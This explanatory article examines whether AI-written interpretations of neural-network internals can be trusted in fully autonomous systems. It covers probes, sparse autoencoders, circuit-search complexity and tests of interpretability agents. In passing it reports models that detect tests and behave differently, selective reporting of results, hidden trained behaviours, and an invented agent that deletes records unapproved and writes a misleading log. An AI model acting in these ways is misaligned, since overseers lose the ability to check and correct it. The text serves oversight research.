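# Why AI-assisted interpretation of model internals remains an open problem for fully autonomous systems

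## AI-assisted interpretation and full autonomy explained

AI-assisted interpretation uses one AI model to explain the internal workings of another model, or of a copy of itself. It is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows, and the largest networks have far too many parts for people to inspect one by one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think some automation of interpretability work has become necessary and that human judgement remains essential.

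A fully autonomous system selects and carries out actions with no person approving them or ready to take over. Driverless vehicles, autonomous weapons and software agents can all work this way. It remains an open problem whether AI-written explanations of model internals are good enough to rely on in these systems.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. Suppose a firm uses a toy network to decide whether to delete a customer's records. The network receives three inputs, each 0 or 1: whether the customer asked for deletion, whether the account has been dormant for two years, and whether the customer writes in French. A middle layer then computes three numbers:

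- unit 1 = asked + dormant
- unit 2 = asked − dormant, or 0 if that is negative
- unit 3 = French

The last layer adds units 1 and 2 and deletes the records if the sum is above 1.5. It also uses unit 3 to pick the language of the confirmation email. For customers who write in English, there are four possible cases:

| Asked? | Dormant? | Units 1, 2, 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
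| no | no | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | keep |
| no | yes | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | keep |
| yes | no | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | delete |
| yes | yes | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | delete |

The three numbers in the middle column are an *activation*, the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. No single unit shows whether the customer asked. Unit 1, for example, equals 1 both for a live account with a request and for a dormant account without one. The sum of units 1 and 2 does show whether the customer asked, because it is 2 whenever they did and at most 1 otherwise. Geometrically, the sum measures how far the activation extends in one direction, and that direction represents a *feature*, a property of the input or of the model's own processing. Real networks contain many units like unit 1 that respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for directions rather than meaningful single units.

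A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one task. Units 1 and 2 and their connections to the delete decision form the deletion circuit, while Unit 3 belongs to a different circuit.

To find out whether an activation contains some piece of information, an investigator can fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers tuned on labelled examples to predict the property in question. In the toy network, unit 1 minus unit 2 is a perfect probe for dormancy because it is positive for every dormant account and zero for every other. Yet the network's decision does not depend on dormancy, even though the activation contains that information. Barez and colleagues warn repeatedly against confusing the presence of information with its use. To show that a network uses a piece of information, an investigator has to intervene by altering the activation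 and observing the output. Adding 1 to unit 1 and subtracting 1 from unit 2 raises the probe's output but leaves the sum of the two units, and therefore the decision, unchanged.

Probes can still be useful as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe one that other researchers built from the difference between a model's average activations on two small sets of prompts. It detected inputs that would trigger a hidden, deliberately trained behaviour, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%, but it didn't show how the behaviour worked.

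A probe only finds what the investigator thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, D the dictionary and z the strength of each dictionary entry. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. For the toy network, a dictionary might hold (1, 1, 0) for "asked" and (1, −1, 0) for "dormant". Added together they give (2, 0, 0), which is exactly right for a dormant customer who asked. For a dormant customer who did not ask, the second entry alone gives (1, −1, 0) where the network computed (1, 0, 0). Real sparse autoencoders leave errors as well, and two of them trained from different random starting points can come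 up with different features.

The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are much larger networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer adds to that list. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its multilayer perceptron transforms what is already there. An activation therefore belongs to one layer and one position. It equals the starting values plus everything that earlier layers have added, so researchers can trace parts of it back to particular components. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from such models, but the method does not label the features.

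### Three jobs for an AI interpreter

Naming a model's components was one of the first interpretation tasks researchers gave to a language model. In a procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, one model reads the texts to which a component responds most strongly and writes a short description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model sees only the description and predicts how strongly the component will respond to new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. A high score means that the description captures when the component is active. Because the procedure uses only fixed data, the score doesn't establish what the component does to the output, and a good probe has the same limitation.

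An *interpretability agent* goes further by choosing and running its own experiments on a network before it writes an explanation. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez sketches one for a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis. The agent turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about which components hold the faulty assumption, locates them, compares several ways of altering them, applies one and checks for side effects. This is a research agenda, not a finished system, though simpler agents have existed since at least 2024. Because an agent can intervene on the network, it can gather evidence about causes. But the same agent picks the experiments and writes them up, and Barez and colleagues note that language models may report their positive results selectively.

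Other researchers train a model to put activations into words. In a method called LatentQA, they give the target model an instruction, such as to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. They store the activation at the end of the instruction and train a second model to answer questions about it. Natural language autoencoders, a later method of this kind, add a model that rebuilds the activation from the text. Such a model can quickly answer questions that nobody prepared for. But it may infer the original input from the activation and then guess at an explanation, as anyone reading the input could have done.

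The term "agentic" sounds similar, but Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) use it in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* for a conversation in which a cooperative model teaches a person about itself, adapting to what that person already understands. They consider this less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive.

### How much autonomy is full autonomy?

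Scales of automation go back to one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles at a distance, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best known today is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from a society of engineers, sets out six levels by dividing the work between the person and the system:

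- At levels 0 to 2 a person drives or supervises at all times.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving, but a "fallback-ready user" must take over when asked.
- At level 4 nobody has to supervise or take over. The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but it works only under set conditions, such as certain roads or weather.
- Level 5 removes those conditions.

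The important step here is from level 3 to level 4, where a standby driver is no longer needed. This step indicates little about the machine's intelligence, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions.

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a software agent as a language model combined with a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it selects and feeds back the results, with no person guiding each step. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text.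 At successively higher levels, it chooses a branch of the program, then a tool, then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build agents at this level, because the risks to people increase as users give up more control.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as agents become more autonomous. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

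The two rankings can differ for the same agent. An agent that writes its own code but needs approval to run it ranks near the top for Mitchell and colleagues and a level lower for Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues count a calculator that runs unattended in the background as highly autonomous, although it has very little power to act. For explanations, the user's role is the better guide because it determines who could read an explanation and whether they could do so in time. By that measure, full autonomy corresponds to driving levels 4 and 5 and to the user as observer.

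By that standard, fully autonomous systems such as the shuttles already exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, but one of the scales it reproduces applies a far stricter test, reserving the top level for a system that performs *all* tasks without oversight. The boundary is also less clear than the levels suggest, because an agent with an approver requests approval only for the actions that someone marked as needing it and does everything else alone. Feng and colleagues also worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers who have stopped paying attention.

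### What changes when nobody approves

When there is an approver, they are the obvious reader of an explanation. The explanation can be slow and incomplete, and the approver can ask for more or refuse approval. Without an approver, an explanation can be useful at only two points.

Interpretation can happen before an action takes effect, but then another program has to produce and check the explanation at machine speed. People can't keep up with that output, though they can sample it. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random fraction of machine-written explanations, such as 5%. At that rate, if every action came with an explanation, 19 out of 20 actions would take effect with their explanations unread. A systematic error in the explaining model would affect all of those unread explanations. An observer with an off-switch is little better off, because the switch is useful only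 if a warning arrives before the damage is done.

Otherwise the explanation comes afterwards, as evidence about what happened. Speed matters less then, but the explanation depends on what records were kept. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis long after making it, while an AI system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers built it to.

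### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation is *plausible* if it seems reasonable to the reader, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes what the model computed. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but a fluent explanation isn't necessarily faithful. It may even contain *confabulation*, a specific claim that is made up. People confabulate too, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological evidence that humans are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their past decisions.

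A *useful* explanation helps someone do something, such as catch a mistake. Barez proposes measuring usefulness by whether an expert can tell from the explanation that the model is wrong. In his example, a doctor learns that a model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in that age group, and immediately sees that this patient is an exception. Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful, since a printout of every activation would be perfectly faithful but would not help the doctor. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because it can persuade people to trust a wrong answer, and in an autonomous system no expert is present to question it.

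### Three questions about a deleted record

Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a more exact standard. For them an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and so it should answer at least one of three questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

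In an invented case, a phone company lets a software agent tidy its customer database overnight. The agent reads customers' emails, the database and the company's retention policy, and it has permission to delete records. One night it deletes all the records of Anna, a customer whose account was dormant and who had written "please close my old line". She uses a second line every day. Nobody approved the deletion. The agent's log entry reads "Records removed at customer's request." Ben, whose account was also dormant, had sent almost the same email, but the agent did not delete his records.

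The log entry is a plausible answer to the first question, but it mentions only the email and leaves out dormancy and the policy. An investigator might find that a feature labelled "request for deletion" was active when the agent acted, which fits the log entry. But a probe might read dormancy just as easily from the same activations, and neither finding would show which of the two the decision depended on.

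Answering the second question requires a *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the behaviour changes. The company can restore a copy of the database, remove Anna's email and run the agent again. If the agent still deletes her records, the log entry is wrong about the cause. Because agents built on language models can act differently on identical inputs, the company would have to compare how often deletion happens with and without the email over repeated runs. But if the email and the dormancy were each enough to cause the deletion, removing only one would change nothing, and the company could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

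Ben's case raises the third question, and the answer could be something neither customer would think of. The agent may have read the retention policy just before Ben's email and long after Anna's. Only a step-by-step comparison of the two runs would show this.

None of this obviously requires looking inside the network. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanation is distinct from transparency, and that varying the inputs is enough to answer all three questions. They make faithfulness measurable by treating the explanation as a rule that predicts the system's output, then checking how often the rule and the system agree, both on the original input and on slightly altered ones. Their main reservation is that somebody has to list the human terms in advance and supply labelled examples of them, since a self-driving car takes in pixels, not "pedestrians". If Anna's lawyer later asks whether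 her age played a part, and nobody recorded ages, the test cannot be run.

Barez and colleagues give another reason to examine a model's internals. Two models can behave identically in every test and still compute their answers differently, and some models detect tests and change their behaviour. A rerun on a restored database is a test that the agent might detect, unlike the original run. The company can recover the activations from the original run if it kept everything the agent read and wrote that night and the exact version of the model, because feeding the same text through the same network reproduces them almost exactly. If it kept only the log entry, it cannot answer any of the three questions.

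## Mathematical limits on explaining large networks

Suppose the phone company did keep everything and can recompute every activation from the night its agent deleted Anna's records. Theorists have proved limits on what anyone could learn from those activations. The limits concern how much there is to explain, how long finding an explanation takes, how many different explanations fit, and how little one popular kind of explanation can reveal. All of them depend on assumptions, and some restrict a person far more than an AI interpreter.

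### Room for 780 million features

A layer that computes d numbers can represent at most d features if their directions must all be at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, the layer represents more than d features, and their directions overlap slightly.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures the overlap. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 or −1 when both lie on the same line. A short argument with random directions gives a number that certainly fits if no cosine may exceed e in size:

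1. Draw two directions at random. Their cosine averages 0, and the chance that it exceeds e in size is at most 2·exp(−e²d/2).
2. N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²·exp(−e²d/2).
3. If N is at most exp(e²d/4), that expected number is below 1. Some draws must then contain no bad pair at all, so a suitable set of N directions exists.

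For d = 8,192, the width of some large language models, and e = 0.1, the exponent is 20.48 and N is about 780 million. Doubling the width would square N. A person reading one feature label per minute, without sleep, would need about 1,500 years to read them all. An AI interpreter could split the work among thousands of copies, so for AI the number of features mainly adds expense.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that features can't always be read back from a network, even when their directions fit in its activation space. The paper's smallest example stores two yes-or-no features in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A decoder can take 1 to mean the first feature and −1 to mean the second. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, this decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear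 probe recovers only half, however rare the features are, so a poor linear probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent.

The decoder fails when both features are active because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is active. No interpreter, however intelligent, can distinguish these two cases using that number alone.

Small overlaps between features add up when many features are active. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps a given direction by up to 0.1, together they could disturb a reading of that direction by up to ten times the strength of a single feature. For random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the typical disturbance is only about 0.11 times that strength. Random overlaps will hardly ever line up to produce the worst case, but feature directions are learned in training, and which features occur together depends on the world, so neither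 is random.

Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Garg and others that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features to read back every combination of them. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination consistent with the activation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to logarithmic factors. An interpreter with more computing power therefore has an advantage if the feature directions are known and suitably arranged, but in a trained network they usually aren't known.

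Networks also have to compute new features from the stored ones, which takes more room. Shi and colleagues cite a bound by Adler and Shavit on computing yes-or-no features, which grows as d²/log d. For d = 8,192, that is about 5 million, ignoring an unknown constant factor. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a more cautious construction by Hänni and others that reaches about d^1.5, or 740,000 for the same d, again ignoring the constant.

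Small details can change such numbers enormously. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses very wide layers that compute whether several features are active together. Using the midpoint as the threshold cuts the number of features the layer can tolerate from m to the fourth root of m, which is about 167 when m is 780 million. These calculations limit how many features could fit, but they do not establish how many a given model holds or whether most of its single neurons are interpretable.

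### The search for a small circuit

An investigator looking for the circuit behind a deletion needs a small one, because presenting the whole network would be correct but useless. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how the computation needed to find small circuits grows with the size of the network. They studied multilayer perceptrons at the level of individual neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it produces the network's output with every other neuron turned off.

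A circuit can be sufficient for one input or for all of them. In the toy network, a dormant customer who asks for deletion gives the units the values 2, 0 and 0. Unit 1 alone exceeds the threshold of 1.5, so it is a sufficient circuit for that customer. For a live customer who asks, unit 1 alone gives 1, which is below the threshold, so the circuit would wrongly keep the records. Only units 1 and 2 together give the right result for every customer.

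A search for a circuit within a network is a search through subsets of its units. Three units have 8 subsets, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for a single input, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Checking a proposed circuit is still easy, because it only has to be run once on that input. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit has to cover every possible input.

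The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard if a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable, because the proofs also rule out five standard kinds of approximation. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal or replacement changes the output is hard in the same ways. The difficulty comes from having to search through combinations. Finding single neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another is easy, even if those neurons must also affect the output.

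An AI interpreter is an algorithm, so these results apply to it. It may guess better and search much faster than a person, but it cannot avoid the worst-case growth.

An easier problem is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as one that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. This takes little computation, because an investigator can switch neurons off one by one and stop just before the behaviour changes. For the dormant customer who asked, switching off unit 3 and then unit 2 changes nothing, which leaves unit 1 as the circuit. But an investigator who starts with unit 1 breaks the behaviour immediately and ends up with all three units, two of them idle. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why a well-known automated method that removes components one at a time often finds something useful, but can return circuits that contain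 idle parts or fail on new inputs.

These results describe worst cases, and training may produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. People solve many NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that searches for circuits that hold on a single input can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist, but this doesn't work for circuits that must hold on all inputs. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods give conflicting results and often return unfaithful circuits.

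Faster methods keep appearing. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network it examines. The reasoning of Adolfi and colleagues suggests that a method this fast does not solve the hard problem in general, though it might still find good circuits in the models people actually use. Such methods therefore refute the claim that circuits cannot be found, but they provide no guarantee. An unattended system needs an explanation that holds on inputs nobody has tried, which is the least promising version of the problem.

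### One network, several explanations

Even with the right circuit in hand, it may be unclear what the circuit computes. Units 1 and 2 of the toy network allow at least three readings:

- **Request:** the circuit works out whether the customer asked, and deletes the records if so.
- **Two groups:** unit 1 picks out dormant customers who asked, unit 2 picks out live customers who asked, and either one triggers deletion.
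- **Votes:** a request counts as one vote, dormancy as another, and a request from a live account earns a bonus vote. Two votes delete the records.

All three readings predict the right decision for every customer, but an intervention rules out the second, the two-groups reading. If an investigator sets unit 2 to 1 for a live customer who did not ask, that reading predicts deletion, but the sum is only 1 and the records stay. The other two readings pass every such test, yet they give Anna's lawyer different answers, because dormancy plays no part in the first and supplies one of the two deciding votes in the third.

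Two interpretations of the same circuit can both be correct if they describe the same arithmetic at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output matches the circuit's within a set error. An interpretation cannot be unique because it depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and at the most detailed level every circuit is an interpretation of itself. Whether the interpreter is an AI or a person, somebody has to specify the level of detail before asking for a single explanation.

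A more troubling kind of non-uniqueness affects *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The investigator runs the network on two inputs, copies the part of the activation believed to hold one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. The score is the share of swaps that pass this check. An *alignment map* specifies where each variable lies in the activations. For the request reading, the map adds units 1 and 2. Most researchers use only linear maps like this one.

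Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They note that Méloux and others had already shown how many different algorithms can align with the same network. Their own theorem goes further: with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

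1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second condition. If an activation still identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm would have computed for that input. The third condition then allows the map to pick an activation that leads to the required output. The map is therefore performing the algorithm, but the investigator attributes the computation to the network.

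Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for language models. The models read sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm picks the recipient based on the order of the names. With a complex map, it aligned perfectly even with models that had random weights and could not do the task. With linear maps, alignment rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

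An interpreter that can learn more complicated maps can more easily produce a perfect score for a false explanation, so greater intelligence does not protect against this error.

Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative again, because the random models no longer pass. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify this restriction. Other researchers have found information that networks encode non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

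Testing on new cases seems a better remedy, because it requires no assumption about how networks encode information. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed when they tested it on another. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels and reserve the highest for accounts that predict the results of changes they were not fitted to. An operator could hide some interventions from the AI interpreter and judge its explanation on those, though the test would cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to hide.

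### Scores that cannot beat a coin

*Feature attribution* scores each of a model's inputs (the "features" here), such as the income on a loan application, without analyzing circuits. People commonly take a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the input does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) cites a clinical-trial study in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on estimated survival.

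Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if the scores for a case x add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline of reference cases:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, the method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone.

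The theorem also requires the input to vary continuously around x and some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple bends elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now take any two behaviours near x that someone wants to tell apart, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. For any rule that decides between them from the scores alone,

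specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Their sum cannot exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

Even for a model with one input, a score that satisfies completeness can misrepresent the effect of changing that input. Let f(x) = x² − x, and let the baseline contain −0.8 and 0.8 equally often. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the average output over the baseline is 0.64. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference, −0.64, which suggests that raising x lowers the output. But raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline points, so changing the model there can produce any score without changing its behaviour near x = 1.

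The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They prove that for simple curves like this one, with a random first coefficient and baselines of this kind, the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effects of varying the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient (the output's slope at x), sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

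The limit applies to every rule for reading the scores, so even a very capable AI can learn no more from them than a loan officer can. It disappears if the reader can run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then querying the model many times with changed inputs. An interpretability agent can run this counterfactual test thousands of times, but a customer who has only the scores cannot run it at all. The gradient is also reliable for very small changes to the input.

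Scores can mislead in another way even when they describe the model correctly. Suppose one sensor records temperature plus an error, and a second records only that error. A good model of temperature subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a score even though it is unrelated to temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods that behave like this. The score is faithful because the model uses the second sensor, but it doesn't show that the sensor's reading is related to temperature.

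### From all networks to one

None of these theorems can prove that a particular model is impossible to explain. Complexity theory describes how the computation required grows across an infinite family of networks, and a single fixed network has no growth rate. The phone company's agent might have a deletion circuit that any method would find quickly. Likewise, a false map can get a perfect score, but that doesn't prove the map in a given report is false, and a misleading attribution for one model doesn't mean the attribution for another is wrong.

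The efficient method for recovering sparse features is guaranteed to work only if the feature directions satisfy certain geometric conditions. Shi and colleagues point out that anyone relying on this guarantee has to check those conditions in the trained network. That is difficult when the directions are unknown. The encouraging theorems also leave open how a small error in an explanation would grow as a system acts on its own over many steps. Researchers therefore have to measure how good the explanations are for a particular model, which is easiest when the right answer is known in advance.

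## Tests of AI-written explanations against known answers

The most direct way to test an explanation is to compare it with a correct answer. For a single neuron, the answer can be a record of how strongly the neuron responded to some text. Researchers can also use a function they built themselves, whose rule they know, or a circuit that human experts have already explained. Nobody has such an answer for Anna's deleted records, but if an interpreter often fails on cases with known answers, there is little reason to trust it on cases like hers.

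### How a wrong label gets a high score

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron's activity from its label alone, and the researchers scored the label by how well the simulated activity correlated with the real activity.

Suppose a neuron in the phone company's agent has the label "the word *delete*", and a customer writes "Could you delete everything":

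| | Could | you | delete | everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The correlation takes three steps:

1. Subtract each row's average, which is 2.25 for the real activations and 2 for the simulated ones. This leaves (−2.25, −2.25, 5.75, −1.25) and (−2, −1, 5, −2).
2. Multiply the two rows word by word and add the results: 4.5 + 2.25 + 28.75 + 2.5 = 38.
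3. Square the numbers within each row from step 1 and add them up, which gives 44.75 and 34. Divide 38 by √(44.75 × 34), or about 39.0.

The score is 0.97 out of a possible 1, so the label looks excellent. Suppose the neuron responds just as strongly to *copy*, which the label doesn't mention. For "Could you copy everything", the real activations are again 0, 0, 8 and 1, but the simulated ones are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of −0.39. Yet if 99 of 100 texts contain *delete* and one contains *copy*, the score for all 100 is still 0.97. An automatic check that treated this neuron as a sign of a deletion request would be wrong about every customer who wanted a copy of their data.

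Correlation also ignores scale. Simulated activations of 0, 10, 70 and 0 would get the same score as 0, 1, 7 and 0. That matters for an alarm that goes off when an activation passes a fixed threshold.

Most of GPT-4's labels did not get high scores. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project, which he started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. We can't tell from a low score whether a neuron has no short description or GPT-4 was bad at finding one.

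### Interpreters that run experiments

An interpreter that sees only a fixed set of texts may never come across *copy*. An interpretability agent can try the word for itself.

In 2023 Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND, a benchmark that tests such agents on functions whose rules the researchers had chosen. The agent could run a function on any inputs and then had to describe it. Even the best agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, often because they found the general rule but missed irregular behaviour in a small part of the input range. In 2024 Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that generates and edits images to find out what a neuron in a vision model responds to. On artificial neurons with known triggers, its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts.

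Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied the idea to language models. For each proposed label, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it. The first label for one feature in Google's Gemma 2 models described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. All the revised labels mentioned informal French, which the first had missed.

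They then counted how often a revised label ranked above the original, with three different models doing the labelling:

| Labelling model | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each ranking included only one original and up to four revisions. If five labels were equally good and chance decided the ranking, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The French example is more convincing, since all four revisions ranked above the original and filled the same gap in it, but it is one hand-picked case.

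The agent also writes its own test prompts, so a label can pass because the agent never thought of the inputs that would refute it. The ranking normally leaves out interventions, so, like the scores of Bills and colleagues, it doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output.

When several labels fit a feature about equally well, the agent reports them all. For one feature, it reported both code and equations and, as an alternative, technical or scientific writing. This part of the design would suit an unattended system, because a program that acts on labels could treat such a feature as unknown.

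### Six circuits with published explanations

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, set a harder task. They collected six circuits that human researchers had already explained and asked an agent to work out what each component does:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
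| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Form an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Remember which box holds which object | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

Nearly all the components are *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other positions in the text. The published work groups them by the job they do. In the first task, for example, the model completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. Heads called "name movers" copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while other heads suppress "John".

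The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it started with standard measurements, proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and read the results. It repeated this process until it decided to stop. It could look up which words an attention head attended to, convert an intermediate activation into the words it would predict, and replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over the study, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

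For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked it for an explanation in a single pass. Another model, GPT-5, judged the explanations from both methods by matching each one to one of the published descriptions.

Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them. The agent did about as well as the single pass, with no consistent gain from its experiments.

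The judging may hide some differences between the agent and the single-pass system. GPT-5 had to choose one of the published descriptions even if none fitted well. The task about years had only two, so a random choice would be right about half the time. Systems that reached the same conclusion also got the same mark, however carefully they had tested it. The agent wrote new sentences to check whether its hypotheses held more widely, for example by replacing the two people with a company and a client, which the single-pass system could not do.

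Some of the published answers were doubtful. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which reads from the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Several heads in the box task also failed to behave consistently as published. An AI interpreter that described such a head correctly could therefore score lower for disagreeing with the published answer.

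### When the model remembers the answer

The circuit for naming the recipient in GPT-2 Small is one of the best known in the field, and the paper on it was available when Claude was trained. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to list the circuit's components from memory. Claude named attention heads by layer and number and gave each one's published role. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

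Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss. While analysing the circuit, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly described the heads in its own words. It also fell short of a perfect score, despite having memorised the answers. So neither a transcript with no sign of recognition nor a mediocre score rules out memorisation.

Claude could also guess the answer. The box task has few sensible solutions, and Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without looking at the network, though it showed no direct memory of the paper.

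To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

Claude saw the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but dropped substantially once α rose above 0.7, both for the agent and for the single pass. Noise would have made no difference if Claude had been reciting from memory, so it was relying on the evidence to a large extent.

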